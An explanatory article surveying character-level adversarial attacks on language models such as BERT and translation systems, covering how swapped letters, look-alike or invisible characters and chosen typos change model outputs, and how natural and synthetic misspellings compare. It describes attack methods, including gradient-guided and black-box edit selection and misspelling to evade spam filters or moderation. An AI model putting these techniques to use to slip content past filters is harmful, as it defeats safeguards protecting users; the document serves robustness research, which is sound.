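# Character-level adversarial attacks on language-processing models: natural and synthetic misspellings, and how spelling checkers detect them

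## What is a character-level attack, and why can one letter change a model's answer?

A character-level attack changes a few letters, spaces or symbols in a text so that a language-processing model gives a wrong answer about it while a person still understands it. These models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to do jobs such as filtering spam, translating, or sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives an example in which a classifier correctly labels the review "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" as positive. Swapping two letters, so that *beautiful* becomes *beuatiful*, changes the label to negative, as does dropping the *o* from *downbeat*. Few people would read the review as negative because of either misspelling.

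The example is one of many. Pruthi and colleagues attacked BERT, a Google language model that researchers adapt to particular tasks by further training. The adapted model classified 90.3% of short film reviews correctly. When the attacker made the most damaging single edit to each review, accuracy fell to 45.8%, below the 50% expected from random guessing between two labels.

People misspelled words to get past software before researchers studied the tactic on models like these. Spammers do it to get past filters while keeping their messages readable, and Pruthi and colleagues cite work on the problem from 2005. Communities under automated censorship have done much the same. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) also mentions misspelling to evade content moderation on social networks.

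### Adversarial examples, edit distance and access

Researchers call the altered review an adversarial example, meaning an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model's answer becomes wrong while the right answer stays the same. The idea comes from image recognition, and *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) applies it to text. Let F be the classifier and x a text that it labels correctly. Then x′ is an adversarial example if F(x′) ≠ F(x) and x′ lies within some small distance ε of x. Distance is easy to define for images because they are grids of numbers, and one can subtract one grid from another. Words such as *beautiful* and *beuatiful* can't be subtracted, so Gao and colleagues use edit distance instead.

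The edit distance between two strings, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The distance from *downbeat* to *dwnbeat* is 1, and the distance from *beautiful* to *beuatiful* is 2, because swapping the *a* and *u* requires deleting the *a* and reinserting it after the *u*. Some variants count a swap as one operation, so the numbers of edits reported in two papers may not be comparable unless both use the same variant.

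Changing even one letter can change a word's meaning, as when *nature* becomes *mature*. Pruthi and colleagues chose their two tasks, judging sentiment and spotting paraphrases, partly because changing one or two letters in those tasks does not change the correct answer.

Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how much a small change in each part of the input would affect the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send in texts and read the model's answers. Gao and colleagues consider black-box attacks more realistic because many models run on company servers, where outsiders can't inspect them.

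The term "black-box" is used somewhat loosely. It can describe an attacker who tests a thousand versions of a text on the model or one who tests none. Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, call their attacks black-box although the procedure edits words at random and never consults the model. Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications*, also distinguish attacks that aim for one particular wrong answer from attacks that accept any wrong answer. Spammers make the first kind, because they want the filter to accept spam and gain nothing if it rejects legitimate mail.

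### How well people read misspelt text

The definition requires that a person still understands the edited text, but popular belief about how well people read such text goes further than the evidence supports. A jumbled paragraph that spread by email in September 2003 claimed that, according to research at Cambridge University, the order of letters in a word does not matter as long as the first and last stay in place. No such research had taken place there. *The 'Cambridge email'*, a page by reading researchers at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, traces the idea to a 1976 thesis by Graham Rawlinson at Nottingham.

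Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, measured how much jumbled letters slow reading. Thirty students read eighty sentences while a device tracked their eyes. In the altered sentences, every content word longer than four letters, about 40% of all words, had letters transposed. The students read normal text at 255 words a minute. Swaps inside the words (*probelm*) slowed them to 227, a drop of about 11%. Swaps at the end of words (*problme*) reduced their speed by 26%, and swaps at the beginning (*rpoblem*) by 36%. They answered comprehension questions accurately throughout, though half of them said they had not understood a few words. Because changes at the edge of a word are known to do more harm, *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading*, a later reading experiment, changes only letters inside the word.

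Replacing letters makes a word much harder to read than moving them does. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which reading time tripled when dissimilar letters replaced inner ones (*prkylem*) and quadrupled when the replacements came at the start (*fyoblem*). The comparison with moved letters is rough because it draws on two separate experiments, but it shows a weakness in edit distance as a measure of readability. *Probelm* and *prkylem* are both at distance 2 from *problem*, but *probelm* is easier to read.

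The famous email was also unusually easy material. The Cambridge researchers point out that short words cannot change under its rule, that most of its jumbles move letters only a little way, and that none of them happens to spell another word. An earlier version of the page, also from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, jumbles news sentences by the very same rule, and one of them contains *magltheuansr*. (It is *manslaughter*.)

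To keep the text readable, Pruthi and colleagues edit only the inner letters of a word and leave alone function words and words shorter than four letters. This is about as close as the literature comes to guaranteeing that people can still read the result.

### The kinds of edit

Research on spelling correction has long used four operations: insertion, deletion, substitution and the swap of two neighbouring letters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) still starts from them, and Gao and colleagues use the same four. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) add hitting a neighbouring key and shuffling either all of a word's letters or all but the first and last.

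Eger and Benz tried to list as many kinds of edits as possible that leave text readable to people. Their catalogue, Zéroe, has ten entries and serves as a check in the last column of the table. All the examples start from the words *human nature*.

| Edit | Example | Edit distance | Entry in Zéroe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap of neighbouring letters | natrue | 2 | no separate entry |
| Deletion | natre | 1 | no separate entry |
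| Insertion | natutre | 1 | no separate entry |
| Substitution | natuke | 1 | no separate entry |
| Neighbouring key | natuee | 1 | typo |
| Shuffled middle letters | nrutae | 4 | inner-shuffle |
| Fully shuffled word | taenru | 4 | full-shuffle |
| Inserted space or punctuation | nat.ure | 1 | intrude |
| Look-alike character | nаture, with a Cyrillic *а* | 1 | visual |
| Invisible character | nature, with a zero-width space after the *t* | 1 | none |
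| Spelling by sound | naycher | 4 | phonetic |
| Removed vowels | ntr | 3 | disemvowel |
| Cut-off ending | natur | 1 | truncate |
| Joined words | humannature | 1 | segment |

A look-alike character comes from another script or symbol set and resembles the intended letter. An invisible character has its own code but takes up no width on the screen. Zéroe has no entry for invisible characters, but *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) includes them in its tests of how models handle altered text. The last three rows of the table come from Zéroe. Its tenth entry, "natural noise", fits no row because it names a source of misspellings (errors that people made on Wikipedia), and those errors can take almost any of the forms above.

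Eger and Benz tried all ten on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained for longer on more text. The tasks were labelling parts of speech, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and flagging toxic comments. They edited a fifth, half or four fifths of the words, chosen at random. Inserted symbols and look-alike characters did the most harm. With look-alikes in a fifth of the words, performance on the sentence-pair task fell by more than 40 percentage points. Spelling words by sound did the least harm, at most about 10 points, but Eger and Benz suspect this is because their generator often returned the original word.

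The ranking may partly reflect how many characters each attack changes, since overall the damage grew roughly in line with that number. Cutting off an ending removes one letter per word, while the symbol attack can insert several symbols into each word. Symbols and look-alikes also tend to break a text into more units than usual, so the end of a long sentence may exceed the model's length limit and be dropped.

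Eger and Benz also trained the part-of-speech model on one kind of edit and tested it on another. Training on cut-off endings, removed vowels, wrong keys, natural errors, symbols or look-alikes tended to help against the others in that group. The two shuffles helped against each other, while spelling by sound belonged to neither group. The fourteen rows may therefore amount to roughly three problems for a model: wrong or missing characters, characters in the wrong order, and words respelt from end to end.

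### Where an edit comes from, and how someone selects it

Discussions of misspellings often confuse where the form of an edit comes from with how the word and letter to edit were selected. The edit is natural noise if its form comes from a mistake a person made, and synthetic noise if a program produced it by a rule. A random edit is applied without looking at the model, while a chosen edit is picked because it harms the model's output most.

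The misspelling *natrue* can come from a person typing fast, a short script that swaps two letters in every word of a test set, or an attacker who tries every swap in a sentence and finds that this one changes the label. As Sperduti and Moreo remark, any misspelling that a program generates could plausibly occur naturally, so the line between natural and synthetic is blurred. Natural misspellings can also be inserted at random or chosen to do damage. Belinkov and Bisk gathered errors that people really made and put them into test sentences without consulting the translation model, which makes their natural noise a random edit. An attacker could instead search the same collection for the most damaging error.

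Pruthi and colleagues' measure of robustness makes the difference in selection exact. Write A(s) for the set of all permitted edits of a sentence s, C for the classifier and y for the correct label. Their measure is

R = average over s of [ the minimum, over all s′ in A(s), of 1 if C(s′) = y and 0 otherwise ].

A sentence therefore scores 1 only if the classifier gets every permitted version right, and 0 if it gets even one of hundreds wrong. A test with random edits uses the average over A(s) instead of the minimum, and the same classifier can score well on the average but very badly on the minimum.

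*Adv-BERT* (2020) tested how much the choice of word matters by putting the same type of typo into different words of film-review sentences. BERT scored 92.9% without typos and 86.1% with one typo in a random word. One typo in the word with the largest gradient, the one the output was most sensitive to, lowered the score to 69.0%, while one in the least sensitive word lowered it only to 91.7%. But from seven typos upwards, random placement did more damage than gradient-guided placement. At ten typos, the scores were 39.3% and 53.0% respectively. Ranking words by gradient evidently doesn't always find the most damaging placement.

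Random edits do a lot of harm if there are enough of them. Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, replaced randomly chosen characters with their neighbours on the keyboard. They measured BERT's performance on a set of film reviews using F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Changing 5% of characters, which affects roughly one word in four, lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.79. Changing 10% lowered it to 0.62. The score fell even though the model had trained on text with the same amount of noise.

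### What a misspelling does to the model's input

A neural network computes with numbers, so the first step is to cut the text into units and replace each unit with its number from a list. The network then looks up the vector for that number, a row of values that training has adjusted to reflect how the unit is used in text. Most of the damage from a misspelling starts in these steps, before the network has combined any words, and the form of the damage depends on the units. One of Kumar and colleagues' sentences, from a film review, can illustrate this. It mentions human *natuee*, with *e* typed instead of *r*.

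A word-level model has a fixed word list, and each word on it, such as *nature*, has a vector that carries much of its meaning. If *nature* is misspelled as *natuee*, which is not on the list, the model replaces it with a symbol that stands for all unknown words and has a single vector. The model then receives "something rather beautiful about human" followed by the unknown-word symbol, so it cannot distinguish *natuee* from *natrue* or from a misspelling of *dentist*.

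An attacker can rely on a misspelling being unknown to the model, because a random edit will almost never produce another word on its list. Gao and colleagues note that there are about 8 billion possible strings of seven letters, while a typical word list has no more than 50,000 entries. The type of edit therefore hardly matters. When they compared swaps, substitutions, deletions and insertions against a word-level model, the results were nearly the same, except that swaps did worse under a fixed limit on edits because each swap counts as two. The choice of which word to misspell affected the results far more than the type of edit.

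The exception is an edit that produces another real word. Typing *mature* for *nature* is a slip to the neighbouring key, and the model then gets a valid vector for the wrong word. Altıntaş and colleagues changed *week* to *weak* in a question about the number of days in a week, and 6 of their 14 models switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

BERT and most large language models use subword tokenisation, which splits text into frequent fragments. A common way to build the list of fragments is byte-pair encoding, which starts from single symbols and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a body of text until the list is full. Common words end up as one unit and rare words remain in several pieces, so almost any word can be represented.

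BERT uses a related method, splitting each word from left to right and taking the longest fragment in its vocabulary each time. *Nature* stays whole, but *natuee* becomes *nat*, *ue* and *e*. The model then receives three vectors instead of one familiar one, in a sequence that rarely or never appeared in its training data, and the first vector belongs to a fragment with its own associations. Kumar and colleagues attribute BERT's drop in performance to this step.

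Splitting a word does little harm when the pieces preserve its meaning. BERT splits *communicates* into *communicate* and *s*, and the two vectors together give a fair idea of the word. In an example from *Adv-BERT*, the misspelling *robustnesss* becomes *robust*, *ness* and *s*, which also preserves the meaning. An edit in the middle of a word tends to be worse. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) adds an *f* to *development*, which its model treats as a single unit, and the word splits into *dev*, *elf*, *op* and *ment*. The splits also differs between models. Altıntaş and colleagues ran *doctro* through several tokenisers, the programs that split the text. BERT's multilingual tokeniser gives *doc* and *tro*, GPT-4o's gives *doct* and *ro*, and Llama 3.2's gives *do*, *ct* and *ro*. They also note that a common typo such as *teh* may have its own entry in a tokeniser's vocabulary if it appeared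 often enough in the text used to build that vocabulary. A model can then learn its meaning as it would for any other word.

It is less clear how much of the harm comes from the splitting itself. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) finds that language models generally do better when no word in the input is split than when at least one is, even if all the spelling is correct. *Broken Tokens?* (2025), however, suggests that some models can cope with splitting. It tests models on correctly spelt text cut into single characters, a form they would not normally meet. Models with only their initial training on raw text produced gibberish, but models further trained to follow instructions coped much better. If those models can recognise a split word when all its letters are right, then part of the harm in *natuee* must come from the missing *r*.

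A character-level model reads text as individual letters and symbols, so the misspelling *natuee* contains nothing unknown, and five of its six letters are in the right place. The error can still affect the model's answer because a single letter carries almost no meaning, and the model has to learn meaning from runs of letters. Suppose it looks at three letters at a time. *Nature* yields *nat*, *atu*, *tur* and *ure*. *Natuee* yields *nat*, *atu*, *tue* and *uee*, so one wrong letter changes two of the four patterns. Swapping two letters to make *natrue* changes three. Real models often look at longer runs, and then a single edit can change every pattern that covers the word.

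Belinkov and Bisk's character-based translation model read each word in runs of six letters. On German-to-English translation, it scored 34.8 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation. Swapping two letters in every word of four or more letters lowered its score to 9.3. They also built a model that averages the vectors of a word's letters. Because the average ignores letter order, swaps don't affect this model, but typing a wrong letter still does.

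Altıntaş and colleagues compared input types by training 14 models that differed only in their tokeniser. One used the tokeniser from a model called ByT5, which splits text into single bytes, and in English these are effectively single characters. On questions with English spelling errors, this model lost 6% of its accuracy, against an average of 14% for all 14 models. On a broader set of English noise, including wrong keys, dropped letters and scanning errors, it lost 14% against 15%, a gap too small to mean much because the general part of the test rests on only 40 basic questions. None of those edits was aimed at a model. When Pruthi and colleagues chose edits specifically to fool the model, models that read characters or subwords were more vulnerable than those that read whole words, because every edit gave the attacker a new input to try.

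## How do natural misspellings differ from synthetic noise?

A short program can misspell every word in a test set in seconds. Natural misspellings are harder to collect because someone has to find each one and match it to the intended word. Most tests therefore use synthetic noise, and their value depends on whether models that handle synthetic errors also handle natural ones. Belinkov and Bisk tested three translation systems and found that robustness to synthetic noise did not carry over to natural errors. Two years later, another group used a different mixture of synthetic noise in training and found some carryover.

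### Three translation systems, two sources of error

The three systems translated TED talks into English. Char2char reads and writes single characters, while Nematus works with subword fragments from byte-pair encoding. Belinkov and Bisk used pretrained German and Czech models for both. The third system, charCNN, builds a vector for each word from its letters and then processes the sentence word by word. They trained it on the talks for French, German and Czech.

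The natural noise came from lists of words with recorded misspellings. The French errors came from Wikipedia's edit history, where one editor corrects what another wrote, and most involved accents, words that sound alike, or verb endings. The German list combined Wikipedia edits with texts by language learners, and the Czech list came from essays by non-native speakers. The French list covers 65,156 words, the Czech 6,036 and the German only 1,344, with an average of two or three misspellings per word. A program replaced every listed word in the test sentences with one of its misspellings, chosen at random.

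Sperduti and Moreo call this kind of noise hybrid because a program inserts real misspellings into the text. The program misspells a listed word every time it occurs and is as likely to pick a rare misspelling as a common one, whereas people spell most words correctly and make some errors far more often than others.

The synthetic noise followed four rules from the earlier table of edits: swaps of neighbouring letters, shuffled middle letters, fully shuffled words ("fully random" in the tables below) and keyboard typos. Each test used only one rule. Swaps and middle shuffles leave the first and last letters in place and apply only to words of four or more letters, while full shuffles and keyboard typos apply to every word.

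### What the scores mean

BLEU, the score in these experiments, compares a system's output with a human translation by counting the runs of one, two, three and four words that they share. Let p₁ be the share of single words in the output that also occur in the human version, p₂ the share of word pairs, and so on up to p₄. Then

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where B is 1 unless the output is shorter than the human version, in which case B is smaller. Suppose the human version is "the cat sat on the mat" and the system writes "the cat sat on a mat". Five of its six words match, three of its five pairs, two of its four triples and one of its three runs of four. The score is about 54. One wrong word in six costs 46 points because it breaks every run that contains it. In practice researchers add up the counts over a whole test set, but a few damaged words per sentence still lower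 the score steeply.

These are the scores of the models that had trained on clean text:

| System | Clean | Swap | Fully random | Keyboard typo | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, charCNN | 42.54 | 10.52 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| German, charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| German, char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 0.28 | 2.96 | 12.68 |
| German, Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 10.68 |
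| Czech, charCNN | 25.99 | 6.56 | 1.50 | 7.13 | 10.20 |
| Czech, char2char | 25.71 | 3.90 | 0.25 | 2.88 | 11.42 |
| Czech, Nematus | 29.65 | 2.94 | 0.66 | 1.41 | 11.88 |

The columns are not directly comparable, although natural noise looks like the mildest kind in every row. The lists of real misspellings covered only 41% of the words in the French test set, 40% in the German and 51% in the Czech, and the rest stayed correct. For words of more than four letters, coverage fell to 25% in German and 32% in Czech. The synthetic rules altered every word they could. A fair comparison would misspell the same share of words in both conditions. Dividing the lost points by the share of altered words doesn't correct for the difference, because BLEU cannot fall below zero and further errors in a sentence that is already badly translated barely lower the score.

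### Training on one kind of noise, testing on another

Belinkov and Bisk then retrained charCNN on misspelt text. This is a better test of whether the two kinds of noise differ, since a model that has learned to undo one kind should manage the other if they pose the same problem. The French results are typical:

| Training text | Clean | Swap | Fully random | Keyboard typo | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
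| Clean | 42.54 | 10.52 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Swap | 39.01 | 42.56 | 2.72 | 4.85 | 16.43 |
| Fully random | 39.53 | 39.46 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Keyboard typo | 38.49 | 10.56 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Natural | 28.77 | 12.45 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| Fully random, keyboard and natural mixed | 36.97 | 36.92 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

A model trained on fully shuffled words translates them almost as well as clean text, and it also handles simple swaps. But it scores 16.63 on natural errors, slightly below the 17.42 of a model trained without misspellings. Training on wrong-key typos doesn't help with natural errors either. Training on natural errors does, but training on them alone gives almost no improvement on synthetic errors.

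Training on the mixture, which picks one of three kinds of noise at random for each sentence, never gives the best result on any single test but gives the best average. To find out how one network could do this, Belinkov and Bisk examined CharCNN's thousand filters. Each filter detects patterns using a set of weights for six neighbouring letters. After training on shuffled words, the weights within a filter were nearly equal, so the filter roughly averaged the letters regardless of their order. The weights varied far more after training on wrong keys or natural errors, and by an intermediate amount after training on the mixture.

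The score of 36.00 probably overstates how much the model learned about human misspelling in general, because the training and test errors came from the same lists. The French list contains about 176,000 misspellings, and the program made about 2 million replacements in the French training text, so the average misspelling appeared about 12 times in training. In German, the average was over 400. The model could learn a frequent misspelling as another spelling of the word, much as it learns *colour* and *color*. Belinkov and Bisk acknowledge the overlap and report that the natural test set contained about as many unseen words as the clean one, whereas synthetic noise raised the number.

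The lists may also explain why training on natural errors lowered the French score on clean text so much, from 42.54 to 28.77. The program replaced every listed word each time, so the model was never trained on the correct spellings of those words.

### What forty German errors contained

To see why synthetic training failed, Belinkov and Bisk manually examined about forty of the German errors. They found that 34% were phonetic. Germans pronounce a final *d* like a *t*, so *Tut* becomes *Tud*, and *Trotzdem* becomes *Trozdem* because *tz* and *z* sound the same. Another 32% were missing letters, as in *sebst* for *selbst*. The rest included wrong verb forms (*wonnen* for *wohnt*), swapped letters (*Eltren* for *Eltern*), added letters, and a few badly garbled words, such as *Deitellhandfachfrau* for *Detailhandelsfachfrau*.

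None of the four synthetic noise rules removes a letter or accounts for how a word sounds. A model trained on them learns to ignore letter order or to guess one wrong letter, but neither skill helps much with *Trozdem*, which is missing a *t* but has its other letters in the right order. Some natural misspellings are also ordinary words, such as *zieht* ("pulls") for *sieht* ("sees"), so the word alone doesn't reveal the error.

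With only forty examples, the true share of omissions could be from about a fifth to nearly a half. The two largest categories also overlap in form. *Trozdem* and *gekrigt* (for *gekriegt*) count as phonetic, yet each is the correct word with a letter missing. Conversely, *erfaren* (for *erfahren*) counts as an omission, but the missing *h* is silent. A rule that deletes letters would therefore imitate more than 32% of the sample, although it would usually delete the wrong letters.

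### A lighter mixture that did transfer

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, trained a translation model on a mixture of synthetic errors that includes such a rule. Each word in the training text had a 60% chance of staying clean and a 10% chance each of a deletion, an insertion, a substitution or a swap. They redrew the errors on every pass through the data, so the same sentence had different errors each time. The model was a transformer, the design behind BERT and current language models, with a component that builds word vectors from letters. The natural errors came from the same French, German and Czech collections, but this study used them only for testing.

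The German score of a model trained on clean text fell from 34.20 to 12.49 when the test text contained as many natural errors as the lists allowed. Training on the mixture raised the score on the misspelled text to 23.34, recovering half of the loss. It recovered 28% of the loss in French (raising the score from 11.48 to 19.43) and 21% in Czech (from 16.64 to 18.91). Scores on clean text changed by less than one point in either direction.

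The two groups' results seem to contradict each other, but their models differed, and their training text differed in at least three ways. Karpukhin and colleagues added deletions and insertions, left most words alone, and kept changing the errors. Belinkov and Bisk altered every eligible word once and reused that text throughout training. An ablation, which removes or isolates one ingredient at a time, shows how much each type of edit contributed. The table gives German scores under maximum natural noise. For comparison, training on clean text scored 12.49 and training on the full mixture scored 23.34.

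| Type of edit | Only this type in training | All types except this one |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Substitution | 11.99 | 20.23 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

Deletion contributes most to the mixture's gain. Without it, the mixture improves on clean training by only 2.5 points instead of 10.9. That is close to the 1.6-point gain on natural errors that Belinkov and Bisk got in German from their best synthetic combination, full shuffles plus wrong keys. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions help because they change the distances between the remaining letters, so the model has to learn to recognise shifted patterns. A simpler explanation, at least for deletions, may be that people often leave letters out, as the hand analysis shows.

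The noise rate probably matters too, though the evidence is weaker. Swaps in a tenth of the words improved the German score on natural errors by 1.6 points, while Belinkov and Bisk's swaps in every eligible word lowered it by 0.7. The heavier noise also lowered scores on clean text more, by 2.8 points for full shuffles plus wrong keys, compared with 0.7 for the lighter mixture. But neither group varied the rate while holding the types of edit and the model fixed. In the ablation, a single type of noise disturbs 10% of the words and the full mixture 40%, so some of the mixture's advantage may come from having more noise rather than more kinds of it. Training one model on deletions at several rates would help to separate the two effects.

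Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, still describe it as an open question whether synthetic training helps with natural errors. The ablation supports the narrower claim that synthetic training helps when its edits resemble the errors in the test, and that shuffled letters resemble very few of those errors.

### Why the gain vanished on social media

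Karpukhin and colleagues also tested their models on MTNT, a collection of Reddit posts with professional translations, without inserting any errors. Training on the mixture lowered the English-to-French score from 21.1 to 20.6 and raised the French-to-English score from 23.6 to 24.1, so it had no clear effect.

This is weak evidence that the earlier success depended on artificially inserted errors, because MTNT contains few misspellings. Peters and Martins, citing the dataset's creators, report that about 2.2% of its English words are misspelt. When Karpukhin and colleagues misspelt a similar share of the words in their own test sets, the mixture improved the score by 0.2 points in German (2.4% of words) and 1.2 in French (3.3%), and slightly lowered it in Czech (1.6%). Effects that small would be easy to miss on MTNT even if the training worked well on its misspellings.

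Reddit posts are hard to translate mostly because of new words, names, slang, emoticons and deliberate short forms, rather than misspellings. The short form *catho*, for example, is five deletions away from *catholique*.

In *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise*, Vaibhav, Singh and colleagues (2019) tried to imitate this wider range of noise for French-to-English translation. They added or dropped a letter in 4% of words and inserted grammatical errors, swear words and emoticons about as often as these occur in MTNT. Further training on this text alone lowered the MTNT score from 14.42 to 13.53. Training on it before about 20,000 real Reddit sentences helped a little, giving a score of 25.05, compared with 23.74 for the real sentences alone.

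Another of their methods, imitating the style of social media posts, worked better on such posts than imitating misspellings. They translated clean French sentences into English and back with models that had learned to imitate Reddit's style. The resulting text was full of translation mistakes and informal phrasing, and training on it raised the score to 20.49 before the model under test had trained on any real posts.

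Synthetic noise can still be useful for comparing models. Peters and Martins tested four translation systems on text with swapped letters and on real social media posts, mostly tweets, that came with hand-corrected versions. For English to German, the systems ranked in the same order on both tests. This ranking is only weak evidence about how they handle misspelling itself, because the systems that handled noise best also translated clean text better.

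### Generators that copy the proportions of real errors

Because the type of edit matters so much, several groups have tried to make synthetic errors more like human ones. The simplest way is to count how often people make each kind of error and reproduce the proportions. *LMSpell* (2025) does this for Sinhala, taking the proportions from a corrected collection of government documents and textbooks and an uncorrected collection of real-world text. However, the noisier versions of its test set have much higher error rates than the original, with 41% and 65% of characters affected, compared with 7% from natural errors.

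*Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts* (2025) models its synthetic errors on those found in Hausa Twitter posts. Its method flags every word missing from a standard word list, groups similar misspellings, and counts substitutions, insertions, deletions and spacing errors. It then repeatedly adjusts a generator until the generated errors have a similar distribution. The final Jensen–Shannon distance between the two distributions is 0.14, where 0 would mean they were identical.

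Two sets of errors can contain the same share of deletions even if people drop silent letters in one and a program drops letters at random in the other, so a match of this kind is only limited evidence that the errors are alike. German *erfaren* and *erfhren* are both one deletion away from *erfahren*, but only *erfaren* sounds like the correct word.

### MulTypo, a generator that uses the keyboard

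A more detailed generator comes from Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. Their program, MulTypo, covers twelve languages and uses the keyboard layout of each. To insert a typo, it makes three random choices:

1. It picks a word, with a chance proportional to the square root of the word's length. A nine-letter word is one and a half times as likely as a four-letter word. Each typo then halves the word's chance of getting another.
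2. It picks a position. The first letter never changes, and the weight rises in even steps from 0.1 for the second letter to 0.2 for the last. In *nature* this gives the *a* a 13% chance and the final *e* a 27% chance.
3. It picks an operation. Replacement, deletion and swapping each have a 28.25% chance. Insertion has 15.25%, because earlier research on keystroke logs found it less common.

MulTypo bases its typos on the keyboard layout. A wrong letter must come from the key immediately to the left or right in the same row, as in *natuee* for *nature*. Swaps occur only between letters that a touch typist types with different hands, because such errors tend to happen when the hands fall out of step. MulTypo can therefore turn *nature* into *natrue*, since *u* is typed with the right hand and *r* with the left, but never into *natuer*. It also leaves number words unchanged, so that a typo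 can't alter a figure the answer depends on.

Zhao and colleagues asked at least 15 people per language whether the typos in each of 30 sentences looked natural. MulTypo generated the typos in half of the sentences, and a naive program that used the same four operations without the keyboard rules generated the rest. In English, people judged an average of 10.0 of MulTypo's 15 sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the naive program's. MulTypo scored significantly higher in eleven of the twelve languages. The exception was Arabic, where the naive program scored slightly higher, 6.6 to 6.0.

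However, the judges never saw any real typos, so a result of ten out of fifteen might match what real typos would have received or fall well short of it. More than half of the judges for Armenian, Bengali and Georgian had only a basic command of the language. Two thirds of the sentences contained 40 or 70 typos per hundred words, and people were less likely to find either program's typos natural at those densities.

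### Comparing generated typos with real ones

In a second check, Zhao and colleagues used real errors and measured the effect on a language model instead of people's opinions. The errors came from WikiTypo, which Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi compiled from Wikipedia's edit history in six languages (*Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, 2025). The number of typos per language ranges from 3,300 in Hindi to 15,000 in German.

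A Wikipedia edit may correct a typo, update a date or improve the wording, so researchers who collect misspellings from edits have to filter them. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues kept only pairs of words at an edit distance of exactly 1. This removes most rewording, but it also removes many phonetic misspellings and every swap of two different letters, which counts as 2. Some of the remaining pairs aren't typos. In one of their examples, French *veux* becomes *veut*, a correct form of the same verb that goes with a different subject. *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings* (2022) uses a looser filter, which accepts word pairs at a distance of 1 or more but requires the two versions of the sentence to be similar overall. This lets in more kinds of misspelling, but also more edits unrelated to spelling.

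Zhao and colleagues tested one small language model on five tasks, adding real errors from WikiTypo or synthetic errors from MulTypo or the naive program at three rates. Unlike Belinkov and Bisk's table, their results compare natural and synthetic noise at equal rates. The model scored higher with the real errors than with the naive program's in 8 of the 15 comparisons and lower in 7, so neither kind was consistently milder.

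MulTypo did the least damage of the three kinds of typo in 12 of the 15 cases. At the 70% rate, for example, the model scored 61.9 on a reading test with MulTypo's typos, 56.2 with the naive ones and 52.7 with those from Wikipedia. Zhao and colleagues say MulTypo's effect generally lies between the other two, but in their scores it does so in only 2 cases. A test that relies on MulTypo may therefore make a model look more robust than it would be against real errors. Part of the gap may come from WikiTypo entries that change a word's meaning, and part from MulTypo's rules, which leave first letters and numbers unchanged.

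### Simulating the typist

MulTypo assumes a physical keyboard, but many people type on phones. *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) models the person as well as the keyboard. Its program, Typoist, simulates eyes that move between keys and text, a finger that lands near its target, and a memory of what has been typed. It produces three kinds of error, called slips, lapses and mistakes. Slips happen when the finger misses, taps twice or presses keys in the wrong order, and they become more likely as typing speeds up. Lapses happen when the typist forgets a letter, with probability 1 − e^(−kt), where t is the time since the last look at the text and k sets how forgetful the typist is. Mistakes happen when the typist misjudges where the finger is or overlooks an error while checking the text.

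Shi and colleagues adjusted these settings to different groups of people and compared the resulting error rates. Each cell gives the rate for people first and for Typoist second, in per cent:

| Group | Wrong letter | Missing letter | Extra letter | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young adults, without corrections | 3.47 / 2.50 | 0.17 / 0.16 | 0.25 / 0.36 | 0.07 / 0.10 |
| People with Parkinson's, without corrections | 12.38 / 12.9 | 1.13 / 2.24 | 6.63 / 2.75 | 0.69 / 0.67 |
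| People aged 67 to 89, without corrections | 5.80 / 4.82 | 10.80 / 10.12 | 4.60 / 0.48 | 0.00 / 0.22 |
| Phone users who could correct by hand | 1.78 / 6.38 | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.97 / 0.02 | 0.08 / 0.01 |

The human figures show that no single mixture of errors counts as "natural". Young adults mostly hit the wrong key, while the oldest group most often left letters out. Typoist reproduces both patterns, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because its settings came from the same data. It does worst on the last row, which matters most for language models because they usually receive text that the writer has had a chance to correct. In that row, people left a fairly even mixture of wrong, missing and extra letters, while Typoist left almost only wrong letters.

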